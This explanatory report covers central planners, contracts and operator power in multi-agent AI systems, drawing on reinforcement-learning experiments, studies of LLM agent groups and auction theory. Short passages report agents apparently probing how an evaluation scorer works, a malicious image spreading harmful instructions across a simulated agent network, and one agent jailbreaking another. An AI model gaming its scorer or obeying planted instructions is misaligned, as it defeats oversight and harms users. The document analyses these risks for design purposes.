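Contracts that need every agent's signature become fragile in large groups. A planner needs no signatures, but it makes every agent's incentives depend on one component. A component is a single point of failure if its breakdown or corruption disables the whole system. Whether a planner is one depends on how it fails and on what the agents would do without it.

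### Four ways a planner can fail

| Failure | Effect on the agents' rewards | Effect on their behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The planner stops | The added rewards disappear | Agents drift back to whatever the original game rewards |
| It misjudges the agents | The added rewards have the wrong size or favour the wrong conduct | Agents cooperate less often, or only at a higher cost |
| It pursues the wrong objective | The added rewards work as designed, but towards a bad goal | Agents reliably do the wrong thing |
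| Someone takes it over | The added rewards serve the new controller | Agents follow the new incentives as readily as the old ones |

A planner that pursues a bad goal can leave agents worse off than they would be without a planner, while one that stops working leaves them roughly where they would have been without it. In the version of Chicken that Baumann and colleagues used, players without a planner reached a total welfare of 5.44 out of a possible 6. If a planner fined every cooperator 1.5, an agent facing a defector would get 0.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. An agent facing a cooperator would get 1.5 by cooperating and 3.5 by defecting. Both agents would therefore defect, and total welfare would fall to 2. The experiments' cap of 3 on added rewards would not prevent this.

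### Switching the planner off

Baumann and colleagues tested what happens when a planner stops. They trained the players with the planner for 4,000 plays, then switched it off and let the players keep learning for another 4,000.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation before the switch-off | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation 4,000 plays later | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
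| Total welfare before the switch-off | 5.975 | 5.995 | 5.964 |
| Total welfare 4,000 plays later | 2.60 | 5.728 | 5.986 |

The results differ because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in only one of the three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so cooperation broke down once the planner's fines ended.

In Stag Hunt, cooperation is the better choice whenever the other agent cooperates more than half the time. The players started out cooperating 25% of the time, so the planner only had to raise that above 50%. After that, their own rewards were enough to sustain cooperation.

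Chicken falls in between. An agent still gains by defecting against a cooperator, but only half as much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The ten runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points, so the average of 53.8% may be part of a slower decline that might have ended much lower in a longer test. Total welfare fell only slightly because it is still 5.5 when one player defects.

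Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the planner even after its payments had fallen almost to zero. An operator who looked only at the payments might conclude that the planner was no longer needed, and might not notice an outage until the agents were defecting again.

The planner was a single point of failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Stag Hunt it was one only early in training. The test may exaggerate the danger for agents with memory, because its players could not remember a defection. Agents that can remember might keep cooperating through an outage if they expected to meet again.

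### When the planner misjudges the agents

In another version of the experiment, Baumann and colleagues had the planner estimate its effect on the players' learning from the moves and rewards it observed, instead of calculating that effect exactly.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation, exact values | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation, estimated values | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |
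| Average added reward per round, exact values | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Average added reward per round, estimated values | 3.31 | 2.65 | 4.89 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner added about four times as much reward and got much less cooperation. In Stag Hunt, it added about eleven times as much, but cooperation hardly fell. Baumann and colleagues suggest that cooperation in Stag Hunt withstands imperfect incentives because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there. Monitoring only the cooperation rate in that game would therefore not show how badly the planner was doing.

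A planner on a real platform would have to rely on estimates, and the agents might make estimation harder. Baumann and colleagues point out that agents may have a reason to conceal their inner workings. They propose inferring each player's parameters by finding the values that make its moves most likely, but leave this for future work.

More observations can reduce random errors in such estimates, but they don't help if the planner starts with wrong assumptions about the agents. For example, more training on selfish simulated players would not have shown Koster and colleagues' planner that real head players withhold their coins when it neglects them.

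### Wrong objectives and takeovers

A planner with the wrong objective can be hard to detect because everything else works. In the earlier example where A's owner multiplies A's rewards by 10, a planner that maximizes the sum of rewards would teach A to exploit B. The planner would observe conduct correctly, deliver incentives on time and report a rising sum. Only someone who asked whether the planner should maximize that sum would find the fault.

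Agents may also try to learn how they are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a real security incident seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. An agent that understood a planner's scoring rule could look for ways to earn the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

An intruder, or an operator seeking to enrich itself, can redirect every agent under a central planner by changing one set of rules. The agents learn from the rewards they receive and can't tell from those rewards who set them.

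But an attacker can also reach every agent in a network without a centre. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which a single malicious image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to one million agents. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If every compromised agent passed the instructions to one new agent per step, the number of compromised agents would double each step and exceed a million after 20 steps.

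### Failures that need no planner

Errors that nobody introduced on purpose can also spread from agent to agent. In another experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about each version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, and no single rewrite caused most of the drop.

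Agents that run on the same model can also fail at the same time without exchanging a message. Suppose each of ten agents makes a certain mistake 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all ten agents make it together once in ten billion cases, but if a flaw in a shared model causes them, this happens once in ten. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, many agents are likely to run on a small number of similar models, partly because the most capable models are expensive to build. Removing the planner would then still leave every agent dependent on a shared model.

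Programs that react to one another can also produce a runaway loop. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and stock markets. According to the summary in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trigger was a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index). The trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

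If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, such a program would sell 9,000 in the next. If other programs then doubled the volume by quickly buying and reselling contracts, the first program would sell 18,000, even while the price was falling. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. No planner was adjusting the traders' rewards, and the danger came from the interaction of programs that each followed their own rule.

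Without a central party, it may also be unclear who can step in, as Reid and colleagues argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. An organisation that governs all the agents in a system can intervene anywhere in it. In open environments with no central authority, failures can affect a whole population of agents, and a single organisation can do little to control them.

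### Groups of language models with a faulty member

Several experiments have compared whether centralised and flat groups of language-model agents can still complete a task, such as writing code, when something goes wrong. None tests what happens when the controller of the agents' rewards fails, so the results apply to central planners only by analogy.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each group produce errors. They tested six existing systems, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical groups, 10.5% in flat groups and 23.7% in linear groups, where each agent passes its work to the next. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical groups to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer and can discard a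 bad one.

In the hierarchical groups, however, the faulty agent was always a subordinate, either a debater or a solver, and never the judge. Huang and colleagues corrupted higher-level agents in two of the other systems. In one, the score on programming problems was 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In the other, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. So the experiments suggest that a central agent is good at catching other agents' errors, but its own errors do more damage than theirs.

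Later work on orchestrators, agents that divide a task and assign the parts to others, supports this. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) analysed failures in four areas, including research and programming, and traced the fragility of centralised groups mainly to the orchestrator. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), one reason is that the other agents generally can't see the whole task. They may carry out a bad plan correctly without being able to tell it is bad.

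Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, got almost the opposite of the 2024 ranking when they interfered with messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Flat groups still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.2% for hierarchical groups and 3.3% for sequential ones. But their "flat" group was, unusually, a chain of agents with one extra connection, which sent the evidence straight to the agent that made the final decision. In the hierarchical group, the supervisor received the evidence by a single route.

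Nearly all of the flat groups' advantage came from that extra connection. Their success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the other groups' when the message carrying the evidence failed to arrive, but the difference was under 0.7 points when an earlier message failed. The two studies are therefore compatible. The judge in a debate has several answers to compare, and the final agent in the flat groups had a second copy of the evidence. A supervisor with only one source had neither, and a planner relying on a single record of the agents' conduct would probably be in a similar position.

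Among the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 20.7% produced no immediate sign. The figure was 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing, because the receiving agent could still read it. A planner might likewise accept an incomplete report of who cooperated and adjust everyone's rewards based on it.

Central checking can still limit ordinary mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared group structures across 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Its measure of error amplification was 17.2 for agents that worked separately and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. The measure comes from records of the agents' steps, so it doesn't mean the separate agents got four times as many tasks wrong. The separate agents also couldn't check one another's work,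 so the comparison is weak evidence against groups of peers that can.

### Backups and frozen rules

A backup planner is most useful when the main one stops working. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that saved state and the ability to replay past steps at the orchestrator improve reliability more than adding another worker. A replacement planner would similarly need the current rules and the record of the agents' conduct. Without them, it would have to learn from scratch, and the agents might start defecting again in the meantime.

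The backup could be a fixed rule instead of another learning system. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of 1.5 for defecting would be enough. If the platform kept applying the last working rule whenever the planner went offline, the agents would have no reason to change their behaviour. The game would have to stay the same, and the system that observes the agents' actions and transfers rewards would have to keep running.

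A backup planner copies the original's mistakes, including any errors in its objective or its model of the agents. An attacker who found a weakness in one could probably use it against the other.

### Several planners

A system with several planners can tolerate the failure of one by using the median of their proposals. Suppose three planners each propose a transfer from a lone defector to a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two propose 1.5, and the third, which has failed, proposes 0. The average is 1, which would leave an agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but the median is 1.5, which keeps cooperation dominant. The median would also stay at 1.5 if an attacker controlled the third planner and made it propose an extreme transfer, provided the other two still worked.

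The planners have to agree on the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a classical theorem that no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement when messages can take any length of time and even one member might crash, since the others can't tell a crashed member from a slow one. Practical systems get around this by assuming that messages eventually arrive within some time limit. If the planners instead send their proposals to a single program that calculates the median, that program becomes a new single point of failure.

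*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) proposes a leaderless design for language models that answer questions. In many existing systems, a leader makes a proposal and the others vote on it, so a faulty leader can waste a round. In this design, several agents answer at the same time, and several evaluators score the answers and select the best. Planners could propose rewards in the same way, but the evaluators would need a standard for scoring the proposals. If they all used the same bad objective, they would select the proposal that served it best.

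Several planners therefore help most when they differ. Zhou and colleagues found that recovering lost evidence worked only while at least one route to it was unaffected. Three planners built on the same model and reading the same log might fail together. Making them different adds expense, and if their objectives also differ, it raises the question of who decides how to combine them.

### Interventions with a time limit

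An operator can also limit how long the agents depend on a planner. This worked in Stag Hunt, where the planner was no longer needed once the players cooperated often enough. The operator of a real platform may not know beforehand whether cooperation is an equilibrium, but could test this by reducing the added rewards gradually and restoring them if defection increased. Removing the rewards suddenly would be riskier, because the agents might learn to defect before anyone noticed.

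Another option is a central party that can only pause the agents briefly. During the flash crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the index futures for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased and prices stabilised. SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to this pause. The recovery began even though the original selling program kept running until 2:51. This is only one event, and the pause may not have been the only cause of the recovery.

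The SEC approved a broader version of this safeguard that June. As CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports, exchanges had to halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests similarly pausing AI agents, or returning them to their earlier strategies, when a system's behaviour crosses a set threshold. Whoever sets the threshold still has some central power, but much less than a planner that can change every agent's rewards.

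Tomašev and colleagues also propose partly separating agent markets from the rest of the economy, for example by giving agents their own currency and supervising its exchange for ordinary money. This could keep a crash in agent markets from spreading, but they note that no single party controls how separate the two economies remain.

Pauses help when programs fail because they react to one another too quickly. They would do little for two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose planner had stopped, because each would still gain 1 by defecting when the game resumed.

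## Whether control of incentives concentrates power

An incentive layer can work as designed and still give one party nearly all the benefit. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, A and B get 1 each without an arrangement, and 6 in total if they cooperate. The following arrangements all secure cooperation but divide the 6 differently.

| Arrangement | A gets | B gets | Why B gets this much |
|---|---|---|---|
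| A planner gives both agents equal weight | 3 | 3 | The planner moves nothing once both cooperate |
| A alone proposes a contract, and B can veto it | 5 | 1 | B would get 1 by refusing |
| A planner favours A, and B can't leave | 6 | 0 | B has no alternative |

The second row follows from the proof that a sole proposer keeps the whole gain, although A would have to leave B slightly more than 1 to be sure that B signs. If A and B took turns proposing, each would average 3.

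A planner that maximizes the sum of rewards won't necessarily choose the equal split of 3 and 3, because all three divisions add up to 6. Baumann and colleagues' planner would tend to choose it only because it incurs a small penalty for every reward it adds or subtracts.

### The same behaviour under an unfair division

To get from 3 and 3 to 6 and 0, the planner can keep the rule that moves 1.5 from a lone defector to a cooperator and add a transfer of 3 from B to A that applies whatever the two agents do.

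| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 6, 0 | 4.5, −0.5 |
| A defects | 5.5, −1.5 | 4, −2 |

After the fixed transfer, each agent still gains 0.5 by cooperating, whatever the other does, because adding the same amount to all of an agent's outcomes can't change which action is best for it. An auditor who checked only conduct and total welfare would find full cooperation and a total of 6 under all three arrangements. To judge whether the division is fair, the auditor would also need to know what each agent received and what it would have received without the arrangement.

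B's incentives don't set the limit at 0 either. If B had savings to draw on, it would still cooperate under a fixed transfer of 5, even though it would lose 2 in every round.

### What an agent can get by leaving

B's veto gets it 1 instead of 0. If a rival platform offered B 2.5, A could keep only 3.5. But if refusing meant losing access to the only market, B might earn nothing by refusing, and A could take almost 6 with B's agreement.

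In the experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues, an agent that refuses a contract plays the original game without it. On a commercial platform, the operator may decide what happens to an agent that refuses, and therefore how much bargaining power the right to refuse gives the agent.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter for a US National Bureau of Economic Research volume, describes a similar imbalance within firms. A central hub can cut a member off from the whole network, while a single member can withhold only its own assets. The chapter's example is a café chain whose local managers learn what their neighbourhoods like. A manager who owns her café could keep running it if talks with the chain failed, but a manager whose café belongs to the chain would have no fallback.

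Their model divides income by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. Half of a manager's payment then depends on what she could earn alone. Suppose her local knowledge adds $600 to the café's income, whether or not she works with the chain. She gets the full $600 if she owns the café. If the chain owns it, she gets only $300 and has less reason to acquire the knowledge. A weak exit option can therefore reduce total income as well as the weaker party's share.

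### Who guards the guardians

An agent that doesn't know others are cheating can't respond by leaving. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguishes the game that designers write down from the "true game", which includes moves the rules forbid. In a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game, no agent gains by switching to another permitted move, but an agent might still gain by breaking the rules.

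In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the 1.5 transfer, suppose A can also pay the record-keeper 0.5 to record a defection as cooperation. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 3.5 by defecting with a bribe. Someone then has to watch the record-keeper, and someone else has to watch that person, apparently without end.

Hurwicz thinks the chain can end in several ways. Some rules need only a physical device to enforce them, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he calls "intervenors", have the ethics and the power to stop corruption below them. Voters can guard the top level by removing officials who tolerate corruption. The guards can also form a circle, in which the first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third.

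Hurwicz acknowledges that the circle works only if the watching succeeds. The guards could instead agree to share the treasure, and he describes an agency where something similar happened. Staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Senior judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation that also advanced their own careers. Ending it therefore took somebody outside the chain of payments with a self-interested reason to act, but not necessarily unusual virtue.

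The closest equivalent to Hurwicz's voters in an incentive layer would be participants who can dismiss the operator. Voting on the planner's objective doesn't give them this power, because an operator can adopt the winning objective and still falsify the records.

### Rules that an operator gains nothing by breaking

Designers can reduce the need for guards by choosing rules that an operator can't profitably break without someone noticing. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study this for an auctioneer who communicates privately with each bidder. They call a deviation from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened with the auctioneer following the rules. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

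A second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, fails this test. If the top bids are $100 and $60, the auctioneer can charge the winner $99 and claim that another bidder bid $99. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

They prove that an auction designed to maximize revenue can have any two of three useful properties, but not all three.

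| Auction | Takes one sealed round | Honest bidding is dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price: the winner pays its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price: the winner pays the next-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending: the price rises until one bidder remains | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner knows exactly what it should pay. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could invent bids, but each fake bid risks driving away the last real bidder. The result assumes that bidders value the item independently, that only the winner pays, and that the auctioneer wants revenue. The problem would disappear if everyone announced their bids publicly.

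The same test applies to transfers between agents. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, A can work out B's move from its own move and reward. If A cooperates and gets 0 from the game, B must have defected, so A is owed 1.5. The operator can't change the transfer without at least one agent detecting it.

Larger groups are easier to cheat. Suppose four players each put 10 coins into the investment game's fund, which grows to 64, so an equal share is 16. If players can't see each other's contributions, the operator can pay each of them 12 and keep the remaining 16. Each player will think that one of the others contributed nothing.

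Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, extend the theory to markets for shared computing capacity. Their running example is an AI assistant on a phone that buys services from sensors and computers in a smart building. They prove that a similar three-way conflict arises when buyers compete for the same limited capacity. In their computed examples, the operator could gain up to about 0.02% of expected total welfare by distorting payments slightly, and 0.9% to 2.2% by inventing bids. Neither trick reduced total welfare, so checking efficiency would not reveal either one, just as it would not reveal the fixed transfer from B to A.

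One remedy is to make bids harder to fake. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) examines auctions in which any buyer can send a message to all participants. But public messages alone don't stop someone from inventing bidders. When Lovén and colleagues removed the check on who was taking part, their verification accepted a false bid.

Lovén and colleagues also consider giving the operator none of the revenue, so that it gains nothing by increasing the total. This fails if the operator owns even a small stake in a business that receives the money. It also doesn't stop a supplier that earns a share of the payments from pushing prices up by understating its capacity. The danger is greatest when the same company supplies the services and runs the market, as platforms commonly do.

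### When agents differ in bargaining skill

Removing the operator from a negotiation doesn't make the remaining parties equal. A LIO agent, for example, could keep nearly all the gain from cooperating with a learner that couldn't reward it in return. Language models with the same formal powers also get different deals.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over the prices of real products. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other. They sampled 50 products from a set of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail. The agents could bargain for up to 30 rounds, and the buyer could walk away.

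Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weaker agent costs its owner by comparing 39 deals that every pairing had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, weaker models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and received 6.9% to 14.1% less when selling to it. Because the wholesale cost stayed the same, the weaker sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage than their revenue.

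Weak buyers may have lost less partly because the discounts were small to begin with. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got only 6.1% off the retail price, so a strong seller couldn't take away much more without charging above retail. The average payment was about $1.4 million, which suggests that a few properties dominated the percentages. The models are also old, and GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs. The experiment shows that a weaker agent can get a worse deal, but its figures are a poor guide to how much shoppers would lose today.

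The weaker models also made poor use of their right to refuse. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.8% as a buyer and went below the wholesale cost at a rate of 7.9% as a seller. DeepSeek-R1's rates were 1.7% and 0.5%. The argument that agents can limit extraction by walking away depends on their knowing when a deal is worse than no deal.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found the same weakness in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable group accepted contracts that left them worse off than refusing in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for the stronger groups. A program that checks the profit before an agent signs would prevent most of these mistakes, but it wouldn't help an agent that accepts 1.1 when it could have got 3.

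How patient an agent was instructed to be had the strongest influence on who got the larger share of the gain. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the division to this setting, which costs nothing to change, so an owner who knows how to instruct an agent could gain an advantage over another owner with the same model. The company that made the model also predicted who got the larger share more reliably than the model's capability did.

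### Equal budgets and auctions

Tomašev and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' findings as an early warning. If assistants negotiate far more often than people do, small differences in their skill could add up. A household that spent $30,000 a year through a weaker agent, and paid 2% more on each purchase, would pay about $600 extra.

As one response, Tomašev and colleagues consider auctions that allocate resources fairly. Equal budgets would give every user's agent the same buying power in these auctions. Suppose two assistants each start with 100 units of a special currency and want the same holiday accommodation. If one pays the other 30 units to give way, it gets the booking, and the other then has 130 units to spend on requests that matter more to its user. Users' wealth outside the market doesn't affect the result, as long as nobody can buy extra units.

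Equal budgets don't correct for unequal skill, since a poor negotiator could spend its budget badly. Auctions can help. In a single second-price auction, an agent's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it, so a clever agent has little advantage over a simple one. The clever agent regains some of that advantage when agents have to spread a fixed budget over many auctions and decide how much to save.

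The choice of auction also affects the operator's power. A sealed second-price auction protects simple agents from clever ones but lets a dishonest operator overcharge the winner. An ascending auction protects against both clever agents and a dishonest operator, but it takes more rounds. Many agent markets probably have time for the extra rounds, but Akbarpour and Li point out that some online advertising auctions have only milliseconds.

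Somebody must also issue the currency, decide who counts as a separate user and prevent one person from collecting several budgets. Equal starting budgets therefore require a central authority, although its decisions may be easier to check than those of a planner that adjusts every reward.

### Whether advanced AI favours central control

The objection that a central planner can't know what everyone else knows goes back to a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI that can do all human cognitive work could weaken this objection by turning know-how that only a local manager had into data that headquarters can use, and by letting one decision-maker process much more information.

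Their case for centralization rests on coordination, which is cheaper through a hub than between every pair of managers. In the model, λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs everyone's assets together, and α is the fraction of its ordinary value that the manager could achieve alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

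λ > 1 + 3α

Coordination has to make effort more than 2.5 times as valuable if a manager could achieve half as much alone, but any gain is enough if the manager could achieve nothing alone. With ten managers who could achieve nothing alone, coordination has to make effort more than twice as valuable if headquarters has the capacity to process only five of their assets, while any gain is enough if it can process all ten.

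A low α makes central control more efficient but leaves the local party with little to fall back on. Being able to leave therefore protects people least when conditions favour a single controller. In the model, the parties choose the owner together at the start, so a manager could ask for compensation before giving up her café. An agent that joins an established platform may never get that chance, because the owner was chosen before it joined.

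Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer some early evidence. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest US retailers' share of the market has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Studies have linked rising concentration to spending on information technology, but these trends began long before AI agents, so they are weak evidence about what such agents will do.

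The chapter also lists forces that work against centralization:

- Some knowledge is hard to turn into data, such as how to read a facial expression or handle a rare case.
- A local agent can respond faster than a distant one and can keep working when a connection fails.
- Nobody can write a contract for every event, so local agents may need the authority to deal with surprises.
- Competition and privacy laws can limit central control, and people may want a human judge or pilot even if a machine performs better.

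Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the limits on what AI can know and process to matter less as it improves, and they conclude that advanced AI would bring significantly more centralization. Governments can keep legal limits in place, however capable AI becomes. Data portability rules seem especially useful, because an agent that could take its transaction history to a rival market would have a better alternative to accepting a bad contract.

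The formula compares total output, so it doesn't show that the people under central control would be better off. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that workers could lose bargaining power and large firms could gain political influence through lobbying and control over information. They argue that the political consequences depend more on whether those in control are accountable than on centralization itself.

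### Limiting a central selector

A platform that needs a central operator could still restrict the operator's choices. One important choice is which agent gets each task, because an agent that gets no work can't earn anything. *Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a paper from the AI lab of the bank Grupo Santander, tested limits on a program that makes this choice.

In each simulation, the program assigned 250 tasks among seven agents. It became more likely to choose an agent again after a correct result and less likely after a wrong one. In the limited version, the program had to keep some chance of trying other agents and couldn't concentrate its choices beyond a set bound. After every learning step, the software moved any setting that broke a limit back into the permitted range. The table shows the final probability of choosing the favourite agent.

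| Simulated task | No learning | Learning without limits | Learning with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 26.9% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Payments monitoring | 22.2% | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| Business reports | 21.7% | 44.2% | 44.2% |

The limits prevented complete dominance in fraud detection, but the other six agents had only a 5.8% combined chance of selection, or about 1% each. In the business reports, the limits never took effect. The limits barely reduced performance, which is less impressive given how little they changed. A simple rule that ranked the agents without learning earned a higher average reward than either learning program in all three cases.

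These results show that software can enforce a ceiling on concentration, but the ceiling in this experiment was too high to give most agents a realistic chance of work. The simulations also used artificial rewards and an evaluator that never made mistakes. A biased evaluator could favour the wrong agent up to the ceiling without appearing to break any rule.

The selector couldn't alter its own limits, because de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz set them from outside. On a commercial platform, the operator would probably set both the limits and the evaluator's standards, so an agent that lost work would still depend on the operator's restraint or on another market willing to accept the agent.

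## Who enforces contracts between agents

Formal contracting has "no concept of 'breaking' a contract" (Christoffersen et al.) because the environment's software makes the agreed payments automatically.

In one of their test games, an ambulance approaches a merge behind a line of slower cars. It loses 100 in reward for every time step until it gets through, while each car loses only 1, so the cars have little reason to let it pass. Under the contract, the ambulance gives each car a set amount of reward for every unit of distance the car is behind it at the merge, and a car that is ahead gives the ambulance reward at the same rate. The contract relies on the software, which has every vehicle's exact position and can take reward from any of them. On a real road, somebody would have to measure the distances, and a driver could dispute the measurement or leave without paying.

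The efficiency theorem for contracts also requires a reliable record, so that a contract fines the right agent. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that the record doesn't have to cover every action if the resulting state of the environment always shows whether anyone departed from the plan, and who. Evidence is often less clear outside a simulation, where a delivery might be late because the courier was slow or because the shop had locked its loading dock.

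### One contract, five functions

Suppose a shop's agent hires a courier company's agent to deliver stock by 6 p.m. The price is $1,000, less a $300 penalty if the stock arrives late. The courier would save $200 by waiting until the next morning, so the penalty should make it deliver on time. The shop puts the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the delivery. Enforcing the contract requires at least five functions, and different parties can interfere with each.

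| Function | Purpose in this contract | Who could block, alter or misreport it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Shows which companies the agents act for | The registrar or software vendor that links agents to owners |
| Record of conduct | Shows when the stock arrived | The courier, which runs the van's tracker, or the shop, which signs for the stock |
| Custody of funds | Keeps the $1,000 safe until delivery | The escrow provider |
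| Settling disputes | Decides who caused a delay | The judge, or whoever supplies the judge's evidence |
| Exclusion | Stops a company that cheats from trading again | The marketplace operator |

AI agents are not legal entities, so the shop can't sue the courier's agent and must first identify the person or company behind it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "identity binding", which means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The identity doesn't have to be public. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers requiring every agent that enters a contract to have a registered person or organisation that is legally accountable for all its actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that would let another agent verify that an identified legal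 person stands behind the courier's agent, without disclosing who that is. The registrar would hold that information, and could keep a company out of the market by refusing to register its agent.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to find an agent's owner through the vendor that supplies the agent, without universal registration. An authority plants a "canary", a recognisable piece of text, in material that reaches the agent, and the vendor then searches for it. Simple canaries were almost perfectly reliable when nobody tried to evade them, and canaries based on meaning survived paraphrasing. But the method gives the vendor much of the registrar's power, since the shop can't identify the courier if the vendor won't search. If a company runs its own model, there may be no outside vendor to ask.

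The record of conduct affects behaviour as much as the size of the penalty does. If the enforcer records 80% of late deliveries as late, but also 20% of punctual ones, being late raises the courier's expected penalty by only (0.8 − 0.2) × $300 = $180. That is less than the $200 it saves, so it does better by delivering late. The general condition is

(detection rate − false alarm rate) × penalty > gain from breaking the contract

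With rates of 90% and 10%, the left side would be $240, and the contract would work again.

The penalty also can't exceed the money in escrow. If the courier loses $20,000 of the shop's stock, refunding the shop's $1,000 won't cover the loss. *Distributional AGI Safety* would therefore require an agent to deposit a bond before it takes on tasks with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. A bond allows larger penalties, but it also gives the custodian more money to freeze or lose.

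Resolving a dispute may require someone to reverse a payment. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could agree to cancel a transaction if an independent third party finds that one agent "jailbroke" the other by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. Merchants may resist this because reversals make income harder to predict, and users may supervise their agents less carefully if they expect to get their money back. Some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot, can't be reversed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

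Exclusion depends on identity too. Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient and that threats such as dismissal don't apply to them. If a marketplace banned only the courier company's agent, the company could start another, so the ban has to cover the company. Even then, the courier could move to a rival marketplace with separate records. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent developer might deliberately limit how well its reputation system works with other systems in order to promote its own agents. An honest courier would then find it harder to take its good record elsewhere.

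### What smart contracts disperse

A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that transfers funds when certain conditions hold. Many computers keep copies of the ledger, run the same program and check one another's results. The courier's agent could read the program before accepting it, and the program would then hold the shop's $1,000 until the deadline.

A smart contract removes the escrow company. No single business can keep the money or refuse to pay, and neither party can back out after the deposit. Chan and colleagues note that smart contracts need no particular changes for agents, because they work the same way between two agents as between two people.

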